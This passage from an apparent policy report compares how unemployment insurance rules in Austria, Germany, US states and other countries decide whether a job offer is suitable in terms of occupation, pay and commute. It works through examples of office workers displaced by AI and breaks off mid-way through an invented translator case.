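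Schäfer had two objections to the 1978 levels that still apply to any scheme of this kind. First, the levels were crude because they ignored whether a person could use her skills in a different occupation, which is what matters most to someone whose own occupation is shrinking. Second, they were based on the belief that less skilled jobs are easier to find. In September 1980, about 62 per cent of unemployed Germans had no vocational qualification, while there were 95,500 vacancies for 108,900 unemployed skilled workers. Schäfer argued that pushing skilled people down a level would create no jobs for the unskilled and would only drive them into long-term unemployment. He thought the rules should demand more retraining instead.

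His argument depends on a shortage of less skilled jobs. It is weaker where AI reduces office work while shops, warehouses and care homes are still hiring, as in the United States since 2023, because displaced office workers can fill posts that would otherwise stay empty. If work became scarce everywhere, his argument would apply in full, because every bookkeeper the employment office sent to a warehouse would take a job that someone without qualifications needed more.

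The present German rule has one clear advantage in cases of AI displacement, which is that nobody has to decide whether an occupation has a future. A claimant whose occupation has disappeared gets the same treatment as one whose employer went bankrupt. But the rule protects skill only to the extent that it was reflected in past earnings. A translator with two degrees and modest earnings can refuse few job offers. If AI lowered her fees or salary for some years before she lost her job, her reference earnings will also be lower, and so will the pay at which she must accept other work.

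### Other countries

Article 16 of the Swiss unemployment insurance act also excludes work that would make re-employment in the claimant's occupation substantially harder, but unlike the Austrian Act, it specifies that this applies only if there is any prospect of such re-employment in the foreseeable future. A Swiss bookkeeper with no such prospect therefore cannot use this ground. However, work is also unsuitable if it does not take reasonable account of her abilities or previous activity. This second ground does not depend on a prospect of return and has no fixed time limit, but claimants under 30 cannot rely on it. In the United States, this is the age group whose employment in AI-exposed occupations has declined most.

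Several countries let claimants wait for work in their old occupation for a fixed period. In the Netherlands, this period has been six months since 2015. At the beginning of 2025, it was three months in Finland, and three or five months in Belgium depending on the claimant's age and work record. Where the period depends only on how much time has passed, it protects a claimant whether or not her occupation survives. She doesn't have to argue about the occupation's future, but she may wait for work that never comes.

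Until 2007, Sweden let claimants restrict their search to their own occupation for the first 100 days of a claim. It no longer does, and Denmark has no such period either. In both countries, as in Germany, claimants have no occupational protection to lose when their occupation disappears.

### Job title, qualification or set of tasks

All the rules that protect an occupation depend on knowing where it begins and ends. AI makes this harder to tell because it usually takes over tasks within a job before it takes over the whole job. A firm may still advertise for a bookkeeper when software does nearly all the work a bookkeeper used to do.

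A job title is the easiest test to apply, but also the most error-prone. If the office relied on it, the bookkeeper would have to take any post called "bookkeeper", even one in which she only scanned receipts and approved the software's output. She could also refuse a post identical to her old one if it had a different title. A qualification is a more stable test, but it describes what she learned in training, and it leaves out people who learned on the job.

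The Austrian rulings come closest to treating an occupation as a set of tasks with a skilled core. The 1997 ruling compares skills, and a later case recorded by JUSLINE states the basic requirement that the office can send a claimant to a job only if her knowledge and skills match what the job demands. No Austrian court appears to have applied these tests to work with AI, so the results below are inferences. They assume that the offer comes within the first 100 days and pays enough.

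| Job offered to the bookkeeper | What the work needs | Likely result in Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping accounts with ordinary software | The core of her occupation | Suitable |
| "Bookkeeper" who scans receipts and approves entries made by AI | Little of what she knows | Open to challenge as harmful to her return |
| Checking accounts that AI has prepared and correcting its mistakes | Her judgement about accounts | Probably suitable, as much the same occupation |
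| Setting up and maintaining the AI system | Technical skills she lacks | Not a job the office can send her to without training |
| Packing orders in a warehouse | None of her skills | Unsuitable if it harms her return |

Supervising the AI is the hardest of these to classify. It requires core bookkeeping knowledge, since someone who cannot keep accounts cannot tell when the software has booked a loan as income. But the job may use that knowledge for only ten minutes an hour, and someone who checks entries all day may gradually lose the ability to prepare them. A sensible caseworker would ask how often the job requires a decision that only a trained bookkeeper could make. The work is recognisably her occupation if such decisions come up several times a day, but probably shares little more than the title if they come up once a month.

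The office must also decide which date's version of the old occupation to use. The skilled core of bookkeeping in 2015 included preparing the monthly accounts by hand, and by 2030 it may consist mainly of reviewing them. An office that measures offers against the older core will find few jobs that match it. A ruling by Austria's Supreme Court, OGH (1992), suggests a different approach, though it comes from another branch of law and concerns whether a person can move to an alternative occupation. The court held that this should be judged by the versions of that occupation that exist on the labour market in sufficient numbers, not by an abstract description of it. Applied to unemployment insurance, this would mean defining bookkeeping by the bookkeeping jobs that employers now offer.

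If bookkeeping includes supervising AI, the claimant can no longer refuse a supervising job as outside her occupation. But her occupation then still exists, and the warehouse job could harm her chances of returning to it. If bookkeeping means only the old manual work, she can say that supervising AI is a different occupation, but she may also have to concede that her own has disappeared. Under the literal reading of the Austrian condition, she then could not refuse either job on the ground that it would harm her return. A bookkeeper who wants to avoid the warehouse job should probably argue for the broad definition and be ready to accept a supervising job when one is offered.

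## Deciding whether the pay, hours and contract are good enough

A bookkeeper who persuades the office that supervising AI is still bookkeeping has a better reason to refuse the warehouse job. In Austria, the same argument can also lower the pay she must accept, because past pay sets a minimum only for part-time jobs and jobs in another occupation. If supervising AI counts as her old occupation, she must accept a full-time job doing it at the collective agreement's minimum pay, however much she used to earn.

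Countries calculate wage floors as a share of the claimant's past pay, as a multiple of her benefit, or from the going rate for the job on offer, and many combine these methods. The methods produce similar floors when she is moving to a similar job at similar pay, but very different ones when pay in her occupation has dropped. By mid-2026, AI had not yet lowered pay in this way on a large scale; Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that US employers had cut hiring rather than basic pay.

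### A share of past pay

During the first 120 days of insurance benefit, an Austrian claimant can refuse a part-time job, or any job in another occupation, that pays less than 80 per cent of her reference earnings. From day 121 until the benefit runs out, the floor is 75 per cent. Unemployment assistance has no such floor.

The AMS instructions explain the arithmetic. Austrian employers usually pay 14 monthly salaries a year, and the extra two are special payments for holidays and Christmas. Reference earnings include a share of these payments, so staff add the same share to the offered wage before they compare the two:

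offered gross monthly pay × 14 ÷ 12 ≥ 80% (later 75%) of reference earnings

If the employer quotes only an hourly wage, staff first multiply it by the weekly hours and by 13 ÷ 3, the average number of weeks in a month. They adjust the calculation if the job includes more or fewer than two special payments.

Suppose the bookkeeper's 2,400 a month came with the usual two special payments. Her reference earnings are then 2,800, and her floor is 2,240 at first and 2,100 later. With the same special payments, the original warehouse offer of 1,600 comes to about 1,867, which is too low for as long as her insurance benefit lasts. An offer of 1,920 comes to exactly 2,240, so it meets the floor from the first day. As with occupational protection, staff must check this floor before imposing a sanction, even if the claimant has not mentioned it.

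The wage floor can fall from one claim to the next. If the bookkeeper takes a job at 80 per cent of her old pay, earns a new entitlement and loses that job too, her next floor may be 80 per cent of the lower wage, which is 64 per cent of her original pay. This could happen to people who move from one occupation that AI is shrinking into another. Austria gives older claimants some protection, because the law can preserve an earlier assessment base for people aged 45 or over, and the office then uses that base to set the wage floor.

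Germany allows a pay cut of up to 20 per cent in the first three months of unemployment and up to 30 per cent in the next three. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, these periods start when the entitlement arises and count only time spent unemployed. The German pay floor also covers full-time jobs in the claimant's old occupation. If AI cut programmers' pay by 35 per cent, a German programmer could therefore refuse programming jobs at the new rate for six months. An Austrian programmer would have to accept a full-time programming job at that rate immediately, provided it met the collective agreement.

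Iowa lowers its floor much faster. According to Iowa Workforce Development's *Separations and Refusals*, an offer in the first week of a claim must pay at least the claimant's average weekly wage. The floor falls to 90 per cent of that wage in weeks two and three, 80 per cent in weeks four and five, 70 per cent in weeks six to eight, and 60 per cent after that. Until 2022, the floor stayed at the full wage for five weeks and never fell below 65 per cent, according to a bill amendment from the Iowa Legislature. An offer in week nine had to pay 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent now.

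Iowa Workforce Development (2022) calculates a claimant's average weekly wage by dividing earnings in her best recent quarter by 13 weeks, so $5,200 gives $400 a week. This helps someone whose employer cut her hours while introducing AI, because the weaker quarters do not lower the figure, but it does little for someone whose pay had been falling for years.

### A multiple of the benefit

From the seventh month of unemployment, Germany stops judging a job's pay as a percentage of past pay. A job then pays enough if the take-home wage, minus work expenses such as fares, is at least as much as the unemployment benefit. A claimant may therefore have to work full-time for no more money than she already receives.

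Kentucky applies a benefit-linked floor after only six weeks of benefit. Kentucky's statute on suitable work lists the usual factors, including training, experience, past earnings and the prospects of local work in the claimant's customary occupation. But under the version in force since July 2023, the state must treat an offer as suitable if it meets four conditions:

- the claimant has received at least six weeks of benefit in her current spell of unemployment;
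- the job pays 120 per cent of her weekly benefit;
- it is within 30 miles of her home, or she can do it remotely on a permanent basis;
- she is able and qualified to do it, whether or not she has related experience or training.

The last condition rules out a nursing job for someone without a licence, but allows almost any job that employers fill with beginners. The Kentucky Career Center's *Definition of Suitable Work*, the state's summary for claimants, presents the four conditions as the whole definition. Read literally, the summary would make every offer in the first six weeks unsuitable, but under the statute the general factors still apply during those weeks.

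This floor depends on the benefit. The National Employment Law Project reports that American benefits replace less than 40 per cent of previous wages on average. If a worker's benefit replaces 40 per cent of her old pay, Kentucky's floor is 48 per cent of that pay. The share is smaller for high earners, because the state caps the benefit. *Unemployment Insurance Kentucky*, a guide for claimants from around the start of 2023, gives the maximum as $626 a week, so the floor could not then exceed about $751. The guide also lists a 12-week limit on new claims at that time, so the rule covered the second half of the longest possible claim.

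Wage floors vary widely in other states. According to the National Employment Law Project, Georgia requires claimants to accept a job paying 66 per cent of their best-quarter earnings after ten weeks of benefit, provided it also pays the minimum wage. Wyoming requires them to accept half of their previous pay after only four weeks, even outside their customary occupation. In Idaho, a job need only pay more than half of the weekly benefit. For a claimant whose benefit is 40 per cent of her old wage, that floor is a fifth of her old wage, so in practice the minimum wage and the going rate protect her more.

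The National Employment Law Project argues that benefits are too low to be used as a standard for decent pay. This objection is strong in the United States, but weaker where benefits are more generous. If a benefit replaced 70 per cent of past pay, 120 per cent of the benefit would be 84 per cent of past pay, which is more than Austria requires.

### The going rate for the job

In Austria, every suitable job must pay at least the wage in the employer's collective agreement. If no agreement applies, it must pay at least the rate set by law or ordinance or, if there is none, the usual rate in the industry or area. This rule covers full-time work in the old occupation and continues in the assistance tier. AMS staff should not refer claimants to a job that is clearly advertised below the agreed rate. But a claimant cannot refuse a referral on the grounds that the advertised wage ignores her experience,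 since the employer wrote the advertisement for all applicants. She also cannot refuse on the grounds that the wage would not cover her living costs.

Under German law, a job is unsuitable if it breaches a collective agreement's terms on working conditions. The federal employment agency also treats pay as immoral, and the job as unsuitable, if the wage is 30 per cent or more below the agreed or usual local rate. An employer not bound by a collective agreement could therefore offer 25 per cent less than the local rate and still pass this test.

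US states have a strong incentive to apply the federal ban on penalising claimants who refuse substandard jobs, because their employers otherwise lose a credit against federal unemployment tax. *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 41-98* (Kilbane, 1998), the Labor Department's guidance to states, describes a two-part test. The state first decides, largely under its own law, whether the job suits the claimant's previous wage and skill. It then compares the job's wages, hours and other conditions with those prevailing locally for similar work, regardless of why the claimant refused it.

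Kentucky's 120 per cent rule does not override this federal protection, which is in a separate subsection of the same statute. The 2022 version in the Kentucky Legislature's *Chapter 21* introduced the rule with "Notwithstanding any other provision in this section", which could have been read as overriding the protection. The current text omits that phrase.

The method for finding the prevailing wage comes from Wagenet (1947), in *Unemployment Compensation Program Letter No. 130*, which remains in effect. An office works through these questions:

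1. **Which work is similar?** The office compares duties, skills and responsibilities, and does not rely on job titles. Wagenet notes that bookkeepers do much the same work in most industries, but that a head bookkeeper who designs the system has a different job from a clerk who posts entries.
2. **What is the locality?** It is the area in which employers compete for the same workers, which may be larger or smaller than a city.
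3. **What do most workers earn?** The office uses the most common rate if at least 30 to 40 per cent of workers receive it, and otherwise an average weighted by the number of workers at each rate.
4. **Is the offer substantially worse?** No fixed percentage decides this, and in borderline cases the claimant gets the benefit of the doubt.

The comparison covers total earnings as well as the hourly rate. In one of Wagenet's examples, most local workers earn 70 cents an hour with no extra pay for overtime, which comes to $33.60 for a 48-hour week. A job at 65 cents with time and a half after 40 hours pays $33.80 for the same hours, so its lower basic rate does not make it worse. Health insurance, pensions and paid holidays count too. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Questions and Answers* allows a state either to add the cash value of such benefits to wages or to compare the benefits separately.

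For someone changing occupation, the relevant wage may be a beginner's wage. Where employers start workers at a low rate and raise it with experience, Wagenet compares the whole wage scale, including later increases. A bookkeeper starting in a warehouse could not object to the usual entry rate for warehouse work, but she might be able to object if pay at this warehouse rose much more slowly than at others nearby.

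### What happens when AI lowers pay

The table applies the floors to two imaginary American office workers, a clerk and a programmer, after AI has lowered pay in their occupations. In this example, the clerk's benefit replaces 40 per cent of her pay, and the programmer receives the maximum benefit Kentucky paid in early 2023.

| Weekly amount | Programmer | Data-entry clerk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pay before job loss | $2,500 | $600 |
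| Going rate in the old occupation now | $1,400 | $450 |
| Going rate in a local warehouse | $680 | $680 |
| Iowa's floor after week 8 | $1,500 | $360 |
| Kentucky's floor after six weeks of benefit | $751 | $288 |

In Iowa, the programmer can refuse programming jobs at the new going rate, because her wage floor still reflects what programmers used to earn. If pay recovers, or she finds one of the few jobs that still pay well, the floor has given her time to avoid a large and perhaps lasting loss. If pay stays down, her benefits may run out before she gets a better offer. In Kentucky, she has to accept the programming job. She also has to accept any other job that she is qualified for, is close enough, and pays at least $751, only 30 per cent of her old wage.

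The federal standard hardly helps her. A programming job at $1,400 now pays the going rate for programming, and a warehouse job at $680 pays the going rate for warehouse work. Because the standard compares the offer with similar jobs, only the state's own test can prevent a fall from a well-paid occupation into a badly paid one.

The clerk is in the opposite position. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays $290 a week, which is above her Kentucky floor. Iowa's floor adds only $70. If a warehouse offers her $450 a week when most others nearby pay $680, the offer exceeds both states' floors, but she can refuse it under the federal standard. In Austria, the collective agreement would protect her in much the same way, while a floor set at 80 per cent of her low wage would exclude few legal offers.

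This protection weakens as pay in an occupation falls. Wagenet tells offices to allow for any noticeable rise or fall in wages since their latest figures, so once most data-entry jobs pay $450, the clerk can no longer object to that wage as below the going rate. A collectively agreed minimum would probably adjust more slowly, because it stays in place until employers and unions change it. Employers could still cut pay that was above the minimum, or put the job of checking AI's output in a lower grade.

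Wagenet also writes that under most state laws of the time, a claimant generally had good cause to refuse a job that paid far less than most other local work she was qualified for. The clerk might refuse data entry at $450 if she could do warehouse work at $680. This rule would help if AI had lowered pay in only one occupation, but not if pay had fallen everywhere. Little of it may survive in a state like Kentucky, whose statute now requires offers above a set amount to count as suitable.

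The National Employment Law Project wants states to treat a job as unsuitable if it pays less than either the prevailing wage or the claimant's previous wage, however long she has been unemployed. This would protect both workers in the table against a bad early offer. But if programming never paid $2,500 again, the programmer could refuse every likely offer until benefits ran out. A permanent floor at full past pay makes more sense when low offers are bad luck than when AI has lowered the value of the work for good.

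### Part-time jobs

The Austrian floor compares monthly totals. A half-time job at a full-time worker's old hourly rate would bring only 50 per cent of her reference earnings, so she can refuse it for as long as her insurance benefit lasts. Wagenet reaches a similar result for the United States. If most people in an occupation work full-time, a part-time offer is usually substantially less favourable to someone looking for full-time work, even at the same hourly rate.

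People who previously worked part-time need a different rule, since 80 per cent of a part-time wage may be very little. Austria raises their wage floor to 100 per cent of their previous pay if at least half of their employment in the assessment period was part-time, meaning less than 75 per cent of normal hours. The higher floor applies for as long as they receive insurance benefit and, like the ordinary one, covers part-time jobs and jobs in another occupation. Staff don't have to check whether a claimant worked part-time, so she has to raise it herself and supply confirmation from her former employers, or give a credible account if she cannot reasonably obtain it.

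A monthly comparison can still hide a large cut in hourly pay. Germany's federal employment agency gives its staff the example of a man who earned €1,500 a month for 20 hours a week and is offered €1,800 for 40 hours, which would cut his hourly pay by 40 per cent. The agency scales the offer down to his old hours, which gives €900 gross and €699.30 after standard deductions. Subtracting €50 for travel and €9 for union dues leaves €640.30, less than his monthly benefit of €730.20, so he may refuse the job. Under the Austrian formula, the same offer would meet even the 100 per cent floor.

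Under the US Labor Department's guidance, a state also cannot withdraw benefits from someone who refuses a shift that is unusual for similar jobs, unless she prefers that shift. If local warehouses commonly run day and evening shifts, the bookkeeper could use this rule to refuse a night shift but not an evening one, even though she has always worked office hours.

### Temporary and fixed-term jobs

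German claimants cannot refuse a job merely because it is for a fixed term, so a three-month contract can be suitable if the pay and other conditions meet the tests. This makes it harder for claimants to hold out for secure work, and it could matter more if employers stop offering permanent contracts because they are unsure how AI will affect them next year.

American claimants have a better argument against temporary work. Under Kilbane's letter, a temporary offer should generally be enough to trigger a state inquiry into prevailing conditions. The state must compare the job with all similar work in the area, temporary and permanent. If it compared temporary jobs only with each other, poor conditions in all of them would look normal. The National Employment Law Project cites an estimate that workers at temporary staffing agencies earn 41 per cent less than workers in standard arrangements.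 With a gap that large, the choice of comparison can decide the case.

Temporary work can still be suitable if it is the norm in the occupation, if an agency shows that it can keep the claimant continuously employed on assignments with the same duties and pay, or if the claimant prefers short jobs. If AI led most local firms to hire bookkeepers only for busy months, temporary work would become the prevailing condition, and a bookkeeper could no longer object to it under the federal standard.

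The standard also covers changes between assignments. In the Labor Department's example, a secretary earning $10 an hour finishes an assignment and her staffing agency offers her another. If the duties, pay and other conditions are the same, this is not an offer of new work, and the federal test does not apply. If the new assignment pays $8 or involves accounting, it is new work, and the state may have to compare it with the local norm. An employer cannot avoid the test with a contract clause that lets it change the conditions at will. The same reasoning should protect an employee whose firm brings in AI and moves her to a substantially different job.

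### Freelance, self-employed and platform work

According to AMS, an Austrian claimant only has to accept work as an employee. She can refuse to become self-employed or take a freelance service contract, even though the Act otherwise treats people on such contracts like employees. The office may suggest this kind of work but cannot sanction her for declining it. An employed translator who loses her job to AI can therefore refuse if her old firm offers her freelance work correcting machine translations, paid by the word. If translation agencies switch largely to freelancers, she could refuse much of the remaining work.

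The exemption makes practical sense because a wage floor requires a predictable wage, and a freelancer may not know in advance how many hours she will work or what she will earn after expenses. German law is less explicit. Its suitable-work section measures offers by *Arbeitsentgelt*, the term for an employee's pay, which suggests that the section is also meant for employment, but the agency's instructions on it do not discuss freelance offers.

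Platform work, which people find through an app or website, may be employment or self-employment. If a delivery platform hires riders as employees, an Austrian office could test the job's pay, hours and distance as it would for any other job. If the platform only passes orders to self-employed riders, the claimant can refuse without giving a reason. The National Employment Law Project says that American employers frequently misclassify workers in app-based jobs as independent contractors, so an office may have to look at how the work is organised as well as what the contract calls it.

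The US guidance defines new work as an offer from an employer and does not deal with platforms. When an employer pays by the task, Wagenet's rules on home workers and taxi drivers are a starting point. If hours are irregular, the office compares piece rates or commissions instead of weekly pay. A payment method can also make a job substantially less favourable if it brings lower or less certain earnings than the usual method, or forces people to work faster. A translator used to a salary could object to piecework on these grounds, but only while most similar jobs in her area still paid a salary.

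Claimants may also choose self-employment. In Austria, if a claimant under a sanction starts a business that ends her unemployment and keeps it going for at least four weeks, the office can lift the whole sanction.

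## Deciding whether the job is near enough

A job that pays enough can still be too far away. The warehouse is an hour from the bookkeeper's home, but neither Austria nor Germany would normally let her refuse the job because of a two-hour daily commute. Both countries set a commuting limit in hours, and a small difference in how the office counts those hours can decide a case. For workers displaced by AI, a longer commute helps only if it leads to jobs that don't exist nearby.

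### How Austria measures the journey

AMS staff measure travel time from the claimant's front door to the workplace by the quickest route. If she has a car, she must use it, and time spent looking for parking counts. If she shares the car with her household, the office considers whether they could drive together and who needs the car more, given the public transport available to each person.

For a claimant without a car, staff work out travel time from public transport timetables, including walking and waits for connections. They also count any wait beyond 15 minutes before work starts or after it ends. If the last bus that gets her there on time arrives at 8:15 and work starts at 9:00, 30 of the 45 minutes count. Staff must also allow for future changes, such as fewer buses in the holidays.

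They then compare the daily total, there and back, with these limits. The table includes Germany's for comparison.

| Rule | Longer working time | Shorter working time |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, set by statute | 2 hours (full-time) | 1½ hours (part-time) |
| Austria, accepted by the courts | Up to 3 hours | Up to 2¼ hours (20-hour week) |
| Austria, special circumstances only | Up to 4 hours | Up to 3 hours |
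| Germany, usual limit | 2½ hours (working day over six hours) | 2 hours (working day of six hours or less) |

Under the Austrian statute, two hours of travel is reasonable in any case, and the courts allow the employment office (AMS) to exceed that by half without giving a particular reason. The limit for full-time work is therefore three hours in practice. The OECD's *Labour mobility-enhancing policies in Austria* attributes this extension to a 2025 ruling, but the judgments on journey limits that AMS cites date from 2018 and 2020.

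Suppose the bookkeeper's husband needs the car, and the bus takes her 70 minutes each way. Thirty minutes of her 45-minute wait before work also count, so her daily total is 140 + 30 = 170 minutes and she must accept the job. If she also has to wait 40 minutes for the bus home, another 25 minutes count and the total rises to 195 minutes, or three and a quarter hours. The office can then require her to take the job only in special circumstances, such as when most people in her area commute a long way or the employer offers unusually high pay, a free company bus or a nursery. If the total exceeds four hours, even these circumstances don't make the job suitable, except in very unusual cases.

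Part-time hours above 20 a week automatically count as a special circumstance. The courts have accepted a journey of nearly two and a half hours a day, 62 per cent above the statutory limit, for a job of 25 hours a week.

A detour to a nursery doesn't count towards the commuting limit. But the office must check separately that the claimant can meet her legal care duties, and this check includes the journey between the nursery and work. A mother could therefore refuse a job 50 minutes away if the nursery closed before she could get back and nobody else could collect her child.

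It is less clear whether a lack of local work can extend the limit. According to the OECD, Austrian law allows longer journeys when a claimant has no realistic chance of a job within the usual radius. The AMS directive does not include this among its examples of special circumstances, but it doesn't present the list as complete. If the OECD is right, a bookkeeper in a town where AI has eliminated office jobs would have to travel further than one in a town where firms are still hiring.

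### Limits elsewhere and the duty to move

Germany's statute, as reproduced in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's 2022 instructions, also allows journeys over its limit if comparable workers in the region usually make them. From the fourth month of unemployment, the office can generally expect a claimant to move for a job outside commuting range. It can expect this earlier if she is unlikely to find work within range in the first three months. She is exempt if she has an important reason not to move, such as family ties. A job is not unsuitable merely because it requires a second household for up to six months.

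Austrian claimants have to take a job beyond commuting range only if suitable accommodation is available there. In practice, the employer has to provide it, which few employers outside tourism can do. AMS in Vienna considers only refugees and claimants with tourism experience for such jobs, and it excludes people with care duties or health problems. In May 2025, these criteria left 10,800 of the city's 113,400 registered jobseekers. A Viennese bookkeeper with no background in tourism is therefore unlikely to receive an offer from a hotel in Tyrol.

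The OECD scores 40 countries on this part of the strictness index, which Mroczka and colleagues updated to 2024. Czechia, France, Ireland, Romania and the Slovak Republic score 1, which means they have no mobility requirement. A score of 2 means commuting up to two hours a day, and 5 means a duty to relocate, which the OECD reports for Croatia, Iceland, Korea and Norway. The published notes give scores 3 and 4 the same label, "commuting up to 4 hours per day". Score 4 was probably meant for journeys of more than four hours, since the accompanying text mentions such limits in Canada, Israel, Japan and Malta. But another passage lists Canada, Israel and Japan at up to four hours.

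The ranking is also hard to reconcile with some national rules. Germany is missing from the list of countries with a duty to move, although its statute contains one. The Government of Canada's *Digest of Benefit Entitlement Principles* sets no fixed commuting time and states that the law does not require claimants to move. Canadian claimants must accept journeys as long as those they used to make or those common in their community. The OECD puts the United States below two hours, but the rules there differ by state. California, for example, has no set formula, but California EDD's *Able and Available AA 150* treats a claimant as unavailable for work if no potential work is within reach of her home and she will neither commute nor move to where jobs exist. She can then lose her benefit without refusing a particular job.

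### Whether strict rules make people more mobile

The OECD finds no link between how much people move within a country and whether it requires claimants to accept longer commutes or relocate for work. This comparison cannot show what strict rules would do if offices enforced them, because the strictest countries rarely seem to enforce theirs. Iceland's law, for instance, requires claimants to take work anywhere in the country, but the OECD found no public ruling that enforced it.

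Norway has the same duty and also enforces it lightly. The OECD cites a study by Norway's welfare administration in which about 31 per cent of benefit recipients who found jobs did so in their old occupation and home municipality. Among the rest, 54 per cent changed occupation and 33 per cent started commuting to another municipality, but only 3 per cent moved house. Some people did more than one of these things.

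Most German jobseekers with low incomes also find work near home. Mense and Wolf (2025), in *Beschäftigungsaufnahmen von Personen in der Grundsicherung*, studied people on means-tested basic income support who found regular jobs in 2022. Of the new jobs, 69 per cent were less than 15 kilometres from home and 8.7 per cent were more than 100 kilometres away. Single parents, older people and part-time workers tended to stay closest, while young, single or highly qualified people went further. The study does not show that the legal exemptions caused this pattern, and Mense and Wolf think it more likely that the law reflects limits on mobility that already existed.

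Some evidence suggests that a stricter duty can get people into work. *Do geographical mobility requirements for the unemployed affect their exit rate* examines a German reform that tightened mobility requirements for people without family ties who had poor job prospects in their home region. Among women without children in regions of relatively high unemployment, the reform raised employment after one year by 4.6 percentage points. But some of these women took jobs in their home region, perhaps mainly because the reform made a nearby job more attractive than a distant one. That would not help where there were no nearby jobs to take.

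### Paying people to move

Germany also pays jobseekers to travel or relocate. Under the programme researchers have evaluated, a claimant whose round trip to a new job took more than two and a half hours could receive up to €260 a month for a second home for up to six months, or up to €4,500 towards a permanent move.

According to the OECD, a 2017 evaluation by Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt found that relocating with this help raised participants' chance of being employed two years later by 24 percentage points and their wages by 25 per cent. The gains went entirely to highly educated men. Less educated workers usually gain much less from a long-distance move, so a single payment gives them little reason to stay in the new place.

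Caliendo, Künn and Mahlstedt later found that promoting the subsidies could hurt people who never received one. Their 2022 paper, *The Intended and Unintended Effects of Promoting Labor Market Mobility*, compared people who became unemployed in 2007 and 2008 on either side of the borders between employment agency districts. Each district decides how much to spend on mobility subsidies, so similar people were more or less likely to hear about them depending on which side of a border they lived. Where agencies promoted the subsidies more, jobseekers searched over a wider area and were more likely to take distant jobs, but they applied for fewer local jobs and fewer jobs in total. An increase in promotion of one standard deviation cut employment and earnings by about 3 to 5 per cent over two years.

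These results are compatible because the first study measured what happened to people who moved, while the second measured what happened to everyone who heard about the subsidies. Only about 1 per cent of the second sample received a subsidy for a long-distance move. The people who lost out were those who widened their search even though they were unlikely to relocate. Caliendo and colleagues recommend offering subsidies more selectively and giving specialised help with distant searches. The German reform that tightened mobility requirements may have had better results because it was also selective, applying only to people without family ties and with poor prospects at home.

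The same problem could arise with commuting limits. If an office makes a bookkeeper apply for jobs two hours away, she may have less time to apply for the ones she is most likely to get. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested a longer commuting limit on its own.

Austria's experience suggests that few people take up modest payments to move or commute for work. It offered up to €4,632 for relocation until 2016, when it stopped because of low demand. It still pays up to €260 a month for commuting or €400 for rent to people who take distant jobs paying up to €2,700 a month, and 665 people received this help in 2024. The OECD cites an American estimate that making less educated workers as mobile as graduates would take a continuing subsidy of 27 per cent of their wages. For an Austrian with only compulsory schooling, that would be about €9,900 a year, more than twice the old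 one-off grant.

### When an occupation shrinks everywhere

Relocation helps most when some places have too many workers and others too few. In the United States, AI-related claims have risen most clearly in the San Francisco Bay Area, so some displacement may be local. A programmer there might find work in a region where employers still want her skills. The people who gained from the German subsidy were graduates like her, but they were men, and their gains predate generative AI. If firms in every region adopt the same software, she might pay to move and find just as few vacancies in the new region.

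Extending the permitted commute has a similar limit, because it adds competitors as well as vacancies. Suppose bookkeeping vacancies and displaced bookkeepers are spread evenly across a region, and everyone travels at the same speed. Doubling the permitted journey time doubles the radius a claimant can reach and quadruples the area. If she could previously reach 5 vacancies, she can now reach 20. But if 20 displaced bookkeepers lived within the old radius, 80 live within the new one, and they have to search more widely too, so there is still one vacancy for every four bookkeepers.

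Travelling further might still help her find a better match, because 20 vacancies are more varied than 5. It would also help if bookkeeping has shrunk in her town but not in the next one. If bookkeeping has shrunk evenly across the area, however, longer commutes mostly change who gets the remaining jobs. If the bookkeeping jobs have disappeared, a wider search would find only other kinds of work, and she gains little by travelling two hours to a shop or care home if those near her home are already hiring.

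AI could also weaken the standard some offices use to judge a commute. Minnesota claimants must accept the commuting distance that is normal for their occupation, according to Minnesota Unemployment Insurance's *Information Handbook*. That distance is hard to determine when an occupation has hardly any jobs left. Germany's exception for regions with long commutes has the same weakness if "comparable" workers means people in the same occupation. Canada's standard should last longer, since people in the claimant's community will still commute to other jobs.

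The stability of the distant job also matters. The OECD proposes that Austria drop its requirement for employer-provided housing for jobs outside tourism, partly because those jobs are more stable. That assumption is reasonable for an electrician but less safe for a clerk whose new employer may also adopt AI. If she were required to move for an office job and it ended after a year, she would have to pay for two moves.

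### Remote jobs

A fully remote job passes any test based on daily travel, because there is no commute. Kentucky explicitly accepts jobs that either meet its 30-mile limit or are permanently remote. The Austrian and German rules on travel do not mention remote work, but a caseworker applying them would count the journey as zero. Employment offices can therefore offer claimants far more jobs, including ones hundreds of kilometres away that claimants could refuse if they had to commute.

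Hybrid jobs are harder to judge. Suppose an Austrian employer wants the bookkeeper in the office one day a week, and the round trip takes five hours. Her travel that day exceeds even the four-hour maximum, but it averages only an hour a day over a five-day week. AMS's instructions treat the limit as daily and do not mention averaging, so she has a good argument for refusing. An AMS office could reply that a job with four days at home is an exceptional case. Kentucky's wording is clearer, because a job that requires regular trips to a distant office is not fully remote.

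Remote work may offer little security to someone displaced by AI. A job done entirely from home usually consists of handling text, figures or calls through a computer, and these are also the tasks that AI can take over most easily. Warehouse and care work, by contrast, require someone to be there. Some remote jobs are less exposed because they depend on trust or on legal responsibility for a decision. But remote jobs, which pass the distance test most easily, may be among the first to disappear, and until then applicants from the whole country can compete for them.

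Kentucky's requirement that remote work be permanent protects a claimant from an employer who later calls her into a distant office, but it does not guarantee that the job will last. If the bookkeeper accepts a remote data-entry job and AI replaces her again six months later, the distance test will have counted in favour of such work both times she was offered it, although the nearby warehouse might have employed her for longer.

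## One displaced translator, two job offers, four sets of rules

An invented case shows how the occupation, pay and distance tests combine. A translator aged 45 loses her job in July 2026 because her agency now uses AI for nearly all its work. She is single, has no children and has a long insurance record. Her old job paid €4,000 a month before tax. She may receive either of two offers:

- **Offer A** is full-time dispatch work for a haulage firm at €3,100 a month, which is 77.5 per cent of her old pay. The journey takes 2 hours 40 minutes a day, there and back.
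- **Offer B** is full-time care work at €2,500 a month, or 62.5 per cent of her old pay. The journey takes one hour a day.

Each offer could reach her on day 60 of her claim, on day 130 or in month 8. In this example, she is fit for both jobs, both pay at least the legal and customary wage for the work, and a few agencies still hire translators. Nothing interrupts her claim, and her insurance benefit in the three European countries lasts beyond month 8.

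### Austria: 100 euros either way

On day 60, the Austrian wage floor for a job in another occupation is 80 per cent of reference earnings:

4,000 × 0.80 = €3,200

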